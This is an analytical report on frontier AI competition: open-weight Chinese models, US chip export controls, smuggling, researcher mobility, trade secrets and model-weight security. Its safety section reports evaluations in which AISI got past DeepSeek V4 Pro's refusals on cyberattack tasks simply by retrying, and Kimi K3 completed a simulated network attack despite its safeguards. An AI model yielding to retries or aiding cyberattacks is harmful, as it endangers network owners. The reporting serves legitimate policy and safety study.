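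| Model | Weights public | Main condition in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Almost none (the standard MIT licence) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Companies that host models for others and have over $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot |
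| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Companies with over $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review before hosting it for others |

One developer's decision to stop releasing weights has a limited effect, because a single open release by another developer sets the minimum capability available to everyone. If n developers are close to the frontier and each releases its weights with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five developers and a one-in-three chance for each, that is 87%, and with two it is still 56%. These numbers are illustrative. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, but a change in Chinese policy could lead several developers to stop releasing weights at once.

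### What a release does to a leader's advantage

Leaders can learn from open models too. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot published two of the techniques behind Kimi K3's efficiency as papers with code. Leaders with far more compute can use these techniques, but Moonshot can't read the leaders' unpublished work. Like other public discoveries, the techniques shrink a time lead mainly by speeding everyone up.

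A company doesn't learn how to build the next model by downloading a strong one. Lambert and Brand observe that if training on a better model's outputs were enough, every developer could have caught up with GLM or Kimi that way, and this hasn't happened. An open release mostly helps the developers and users furthest behind, and does much less for a competitor trying to overtake the leader.

The larger threat to a leader may be commercial. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and one investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests. If customers move to cheaper models, leaders will have less money for compute, which will later shrink their lead. But Lambert and Brand expect the most advanced work, such as finding new drugs or mathematical proofs, to stay with the leaders' best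 models for quite a long time, and they expect leaders to increasingly restrict access to those models.

### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company's reason was that the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners had access to it, in controlled environments.

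Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise, but according to the model card, its cyber capability developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well below Fable 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

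Two weeks was long enough to look for problems and give some defenders a head start, but not to make the model permanently safe. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

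### Safety arguments on both sides

Most proposals for making AI safe assume that a few companies run the powerful models and can control who uses them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that releases like Kimi K3 completely change this. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, but AISI, which does not, makes much the same point and adds that the main safeguard left in an open model, training it to refuse harmful requests, is often easy to reverse.

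Attackers may not need to remove an open model's safeguards. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyberattacks, the model occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on a network called "The Last Ones". Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long run on such a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

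Open weights also help defenders. AISI values being able to run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and some of its safety research requires access to weights. When Hugging Face investigated a breach by OpenAI's models in July 2026, guardrails on the leading American models blocked the work, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Lambert and Brand consider this one of the best arguments against a ban, because attackers around the world would keep the models while American defenders lost them. The incident is weaker evidence for releasing weights, since closed developers could solve the same problem by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders.

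The size of the danger is also disputed. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that the alarm may be overstated, because Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on a target in the ExploitBench part of the joint British and American tests. But those tests came before GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes faster and using the same model to look for flaws first. Whether the release helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly software makers do this, and the time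 they have to prepare is the lag between closed and open models.

### Why the United States had not banned Chinese open models

American officials considered restrictions well before Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List and circulated draft rules against their open models. The White House discussed letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted legal responsibility. The government dropped these ideas because some officials thought heavy regulation would slow American AI.

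Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026, after some of those officials had left. Senior officials weighed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, then backed off after protests from the technology industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would use national security to lock in their market position. The executives' companies also had a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft and Google sell access to them. OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open weights, yet The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight* cites a New York Times report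 that the company was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones.

Diplomacy also discouraged a ban, as industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. A ban would have applied only to American users, leaving copies abroad unaffected.

The government also left open models out of its new testing programme. On 4 August, the White House told companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The exemption may change little in practice, because the programme is voluntary and the government can test any open model once the weights are public. But it needs the developer's help to test a model before release, and later tests come too late to stop the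 release.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that there had still been no Entity List action by mid-October. Congress was considering two narrower measures, but neither had become law. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from ten named Chinese companies at the Defense Department, including models that others derive from them. The ban on derived models could be hard to enforce, since a company can retrain downloaded weights and rename the result.

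Restricting what developers need for their next models may affect the floor more than restricting use. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on anonymous sources, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, partly because defences against distillation had improved, and that the rule could delay the model until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model. Moonshot, which depends more on overseas chips, might not release Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027, a year after K3, compared with a previous gap of six months between its major releases.

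## Shared chips and export controls

Most AI developers get their chips from the same few companies. Nvidia designs the most popular ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies them with data. Developers can also rent chips from cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. So when Nvidia releases a faster chip, the leader's rivals can soon get it too, and everyone's compute rises together. Like public discoveries, this shrinks the leader's lead in time even if it still has the same multiple of its rivals' compute.

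Rivals don't get equal numbers of chips, though. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote that TSMC and the main memory suppliers had far more orders in 2026 than they could fill, and that some customers were offering twice the usual price. This favors the richest developers. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

Governments can also decide who may buy chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues judged in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing but are only level with China in AI models. That is generous to China, since others have found its models several months behind. But the comparison explains why Washington has concentrated on chips, where its advantage is largest. Export controls can widen the American lead over China, but not one American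 company's lead over another, because American companies can all still buy the same chips.

### From chipmaking to remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the controls. They apply at several stages, and BIS has often added a stage after Chinese companies found a way around the earlier ones.

The first stage is the equipment for making chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that this has left China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, stuck with an older generation of technology. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory. *The Bureau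 of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes these controls as part of an effort to delay China's advanced AI.

A Chinese company could still design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set procedures for factories and packaging companies to check their customers. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for example if the US government has approved the designer.

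The next stage is the sale of finished chips. BIS introduced its main restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies based in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because the requirement's status had become unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

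In January 2026, BIS loosened its rules by agreeing to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under the new conditions, a seller can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users, and the order must not divert factory capacity from American customers. IFP doubts that sellers can meet the second condition while the factories are full. It argues that making the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had already produced for China probably reduced the supply of chips for the United States.

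An earlier attempt to control the worldwide chip supply failed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put countries into three tiers with different limits and controlled the export of some model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. One of its reasons, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, was that putting dozens of countries in the second tier would damage relations with them.

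A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run its programs on them. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

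### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an IFP estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. At a summit in Beijing, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at between 10 and 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

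80,000 Hours applies the figure of 16 to the two countries as a whole, but the national gap is probably smaller. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* puts it at roughly ten. Combining other estimates gives an even lower figure. Companies sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s from 2022 to 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. If three quarters of that computing power is in the United States and China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s, the American advantage is between five and six times. This result is rough because the numbers come from different authors and dates. A national total also includes chips that never train a frontier model, and a few American developers may hold an unusually large share of their country's chips.

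Nobody can count China's chips directly. The figure of 2.7 million comes from a ChinaTalk writer who added up legal shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated use of Western clouds. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known workloads and reached 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second author already knew the first result and admitted that much of the work was guesswork.

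Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and then allowed for undetected cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate smuggling in 2024 alone.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range | Source |
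|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of top US developers, as a multiple of Chinese developers' | 16 | Not given | IFP, via ChinaTalk |
| China's total, in H100-equivalents | 2.7 million by supply, 2.8 million by demand | Not given | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, in H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled to China in 2024, in chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | CNAS |
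| Available to rent worldwide, in H100-equivalents | 9 million | Not given | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |

Epoch AI's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's compute. The share would be a fifth at the low end of Epoch's range and more than half at the high end. These shares assume that China bought legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That figure is inferred from the known smuggling cases, which equal roughly a quarter of it.

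Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons.

The rental figure of nine million H100-equivalents covers chips that customers of any nationality could rent, and Chinese companies use only some of them. 80,000 Hours calls renting the largest of China's routes to American chips and says most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Elsewhere, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent chips from Oracle. The White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The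 Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS extended the controls to renting in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

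"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gives 330 because it counts newer chips, each more than twice as powerful.

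The threshold is low for a frontier developer. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, and more than four years for Epoch's speculative estimate of o1, which is ten times larger. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

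BIS tried to block the obvious ways around the threshold. Capacity is added up across data centres that share resources and workloads. An operator that starts renting to Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs authorisation for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing them. If a data centre operator won't identify its customers, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before shipping anything, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

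The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are used for, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips in those countries. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the country tiers and the control on model weights.

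The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, which BIS dates to 19 November 2026. News reports disagree about the effective date. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report from 16 November, describes the rule as effective immediately, but that was the day BIS filed it for public inspection. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

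Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS now maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, because exporting chips to a third country for a Chinese company's use already counted as exporting them "for" that company. It applies this older restriction when a Chinese customer uses more than half of a data centre's compute. But BIS's earlier advice exempted cloud services, and the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over them. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS had the authority to impose the whole rule.

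The government was also divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of a split between departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and several others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump told reporters there were "two different views", one favouring a friendlier approach and the other willing to risk a confrontation, and that he found both acceptable.

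The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy drove the decision. If he is right, the timing had little to do with how close Chinese models were to the frontier.

### Effects on compute and on models

Export controls have reduced the compute that reaches China when governments enforce them. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of those servers may have taken another route. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in Asia had spare capacity by late 2026, after the United States tightened its rules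 on lending compute to Chinese companies.

The cause of the delays at Zhipu (Z.ai) is less clear. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes them to reduced access to advanced chips, while the Business Times report also lists better defences against distillation as a cause. The November rule alone can't explain much of a missed November release, because it took effect on the 19th and gave existing data centres another 90 days. If a chip shortage did delay the model, earlier enforcement, or operators cutting off Chinese customers before they had to, probably caused most of it.

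DeepSeek has responded by adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which means moving code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative. The work takes engineers away from other projects, but once it is done, DeepSeek will be less exposed to new American export controls.

The controls' effect on the capability of Chinese models is much less clear. The controls became stricter overall after October 2022, despite some loosening, but Chinese models still trailed by only about seven months on average on Epoch AI's index. In May 2026 CAISI reported that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, so Chinese developers seem to make up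 much of the difference in other ways.

Anthropic nevertheless calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small lag to Chinese developers' talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because a large lag would be taken as evidence that the controls work and a small one as evidence of loopholes. A better test will be whether the lag grows in the year or so after the rental route closes, although stronger defences against distillation, which arrived at about the same time, would also widen it.

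Compute matters for running models as well as training them. ChinaTalk argues that a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model, and so put many more "AI workers" into research or business. Chinese models could therefore match American ones on benchmarks while China still had far less AI labour. Open weights don't remove this limit. Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it takes advanced data-centre chips, and CFR points out that American companies make nearly all of them.

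### Arguments against the controls

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and eventually stop needing America's. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes an aggressive Chinese effort to localise nearly every major part of the semiconductor supply chain in response to the controls. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was improving on many measures, but they did not expect China to overtake the West.

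China would probably pursue self-sufficiency in chips even if the United States sold it better ones, though developers would then have less reason to use domestic chips. When the United States allowed H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. The companies still needed compute, so they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

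Domestic chips are also a long way from replacing imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, with memory as the main constraint. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should then grow, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. CFR made deliberately generous assumptions, with Huawei producing 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. It still found that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

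There is a similar gap between individual chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform between 35 and 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data to and from it about five times as fast. Huawei can compensate by linking more chips together, but it then has to make more chips, and it is short of the memory they need.

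*America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, argues that the United States can keep China from advanced AI only temporarily, perhaps for a handful of years, and that shutting China out will persuade authoritarian states to develop frontier AI without American input. It recommends that the United States instead promote rules that apply to everyone. A few years could be enough for someone who wants a lead only to buy time for safety, so the objection has more force against a strategy that needs the lead to last.

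Controls also hurt sellers and allies. Huang complained that Nvidia had lost its Chinese market because of them. IFP replies that the factories are full, so another buyer, most likely an American company, will take any chip that doesn't go to China. This applies to new chips, but it doesn't help the owner of a half-empty data centre in Malaysia built for Chinese customers. The November rule also gives American buyers in the five listed countries an exemption that local companies don't have. China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. BIS has made exceptions for partners, though. In July 2026 it announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there could receive advanced chips without a licence.

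Finally, controls often take effect after developers already have the chips. Washington closed the rental route three years after it restricted sales to Chinese companies abroad, and smuggled chips keep working despite the controls. But old chips soon become a small part of total compute. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. After 18 months, companies elsewhere would be adding four times as much compute each quarter as they were when the rule came in, while a developer that could no longer buy or rent new chips would still have only its old ones. The November rule also formally covers chips already installed in foreign data centres, but its effect on them depends on whether operators tell BIS who their customers are, and on how many of them BIS can check.

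## People who move, and stolen secrets and weights

Export controls can keep chips out of a country, but not the knowledge that employees take with them when they change jobs. Much of a leader's advantage is knowledge of this kind. Economists call it tacit knowledge, meaning skill and experience that a person can use but has never fully written down. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier AI knowledge as "highly tacit and fast-moving", because it consists partly of rules of thumb that are hard to put in a textbook.

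### What a researcher carries

A company's papers and products show which methods worked but rarely which ones failed. Suppose a follower knows that a leader has solved some problem and has ten plausible methods to try, only one of which works. If each takes two weeks to test and the follower tests them one at a time, it will need 5.5 tests on average, or 11 weeks. A new employee who remembers the answer reduces this to one test and saves nine weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but nine weeks is a lot when most measured lags are between three and eight months. A company with enough chips to test all ten methods at once would also finish in two weeks, so the hire would save it compute but no time. Hiring therefore saves the most time for followers that are short of compute.

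Some of this knowledge is easy to pass on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts in AI and security. The participants thought some of the most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism in the Transformer, are compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Other methods are much harder to take because a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the finished product, so a follower has to discover it independently or learn it from someone who knows it.

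People can also share what they know without changing employers. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a press report that researchers from rival companies have lived in the same group houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. One of them called the leading researchers' shared know-how "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate.

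The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* argues that a star's performance often depends on colleagues, culture and processes that the star leaves behind when they change jobs, and notes that people promoted from within do better on average than outside hires. A researcher who moves can probably bring the answer to a specific question, such as which of ten methods works, more easily than their old team's general ability to do research. This may be one reason companies try to hire several members of a team together.

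### Who moves, and where they go

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data on these moves between employers, covering 2010 to 2022. In 2022, 73% of the people who moved from AI jobs went to the 10% of firms that attracted the most of them, up from 56% in 2010. But firms' positions were less stable than in other kinds of work. In the United States, about 73% of the most central firms in the AI network were still central a year later, compared with 90% in the network for other jobs.

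These data cover any firm with AI staff, including Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, and end before the current competition between frontier developers. They also leave out China and all moves between the regions studied, so they can't be used to measure how much knowledge crosses the Pacific. Baviskar and colleagues found that the former students of about 2,000 leading AI scientists were less concentrated, spreading across many industries in the United States. Firms that hired them became 8 to 13% more productive, but this result is also for firms in general, not frontier developers, and the hiring may not have caused the gains, since better-run firms may be better at attracting such people.

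Meta made the most conspicuous attempt to buy its way to the frontier. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. It then reportedly hired as many as ten of OpenAI's top researchers (*Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, a press article from August 2025). Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a reported offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years. Keenable's *Meta pulled 13 researchers straight out of OpenAI* (2026), which was compiled automatically, lists 29 publicly reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to early September 2026, 19 of them in June and July 2025. Another Keenable list has 46 over roughly the same period, so the totals depend heavily on what counts as a move.

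It is hard to judge how much the hiring has helped Meta's models. Muse Spark came out in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring peaked, and Epoch AI still considered the outcome an open question that month. Even a strong model would not be clear evidence of what the new staff had contributed, because Meta was also spending enormous sums on compute.

Former employees can also start a competitor, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic eventually reached the frontier, but that took years and billions of dollars of compute, and few new companies can raise that much. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has had trouble keeping its staff. Three of its co-founders returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, and all three had moved again by August, according to Keenable's *The AI talent war* (2026).

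Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the Thinking Machines departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Google and Meta offer shares that staff can sell within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic employees could expect large payouts from a stock market listing. A young company can usually offer only shares that may be worth something years later. Some researchers leave rich companies for poorer ones, such as OpenAI staff who join the French company Mistral, but Epoch AI points out that many go the other way, especially from universities to industry. These moves therefore spread knowledge but don't necessarily help followers more than leaders.

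American AI companies also pay more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or about $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

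More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. These researchers can help Chinese developers find their own methods and reproduce other people's. But someone who has never worked at OpenAI or Google doesn't know which experiments failed there, and if most of the Chinese researchers who do know stay in the United States, Chinese developers learn little about those failures through hiring.

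### Non-competes and trade secrets

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, makes nearly all non-compete contracts void, so employers there generally can't stop a researcher from immediately joining a rival. A twelve-month ban would do a lot to preserve leads, because much of what the researcher knew would be out of date or public by the time it expired. Some of it would still be valuable, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that secret methods can stay useful for a few weeks to several years.

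Employers can still sue over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Someone who changes jobs may use general skills but not the old employer's secrets, even from memory. But it is much easier to prove that someone copied files than that they used something they remembered.

Trade secret suits over departing employees are hard to win, as Elon Musk's company xAI found when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February because xAI had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, not that OpenAI had done anything wrong, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint, and she dismissed it for good in June. She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work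 is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If other courts agree, companies can question new hires fairly freely. xAI also sued one of its former engineers separately, and such suits may deter people from taking documents.

The most prominent criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal account. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. He then founded a company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document cited his experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

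In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found no sign at the trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

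The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, although the guidelines suggested six months at most, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The punishments came more than three years after the copying began, so even a successful prosecution would not have protected a lead measured in months. A year in prison is also not a strong deterrent when the knowledge could be worth millions.

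### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would have a more sudden effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method helps only a thief with the compute, data and engineers to use it. But a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For example, a company that learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) before its inventors published it could have made all its later models more useful.

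A follower that stole the leader's newest weights would immediately catch up to that model, however far behind it had been, though it would need enough advanced chips to run the model widely. It would fall behind again as the leader improved, but more slowly than before, because the stolen model would be a better starting point for further training. The follower could also distil the model without fake accounts and see any reasoning that the leader hides from customers. If the model were good enough to do AI research, the follower might keep up for much longer, which was Aschenbrenner's main fear.

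### Levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. These levels are the standard way to describe protection against theft, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted them to secret methods.

| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop | Measures needed to protect secret methods |
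|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Established company practices, with access limited to those who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal classification, programmes against insider threats, separated networks |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on remote work, travel and communication |
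| 5 | Top-priority operations by those same states | Stricter forms of the measures at level 4, probably with government help |

The higher security levels greatly hinder research. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but many employees need to know its methods to do their work. At levels 4 and 5, a company would have to divide that knowledge among separate groups so that few people know all of it. This would probably slow the leader's progress and so reduce the lead that the security was meant to protect.

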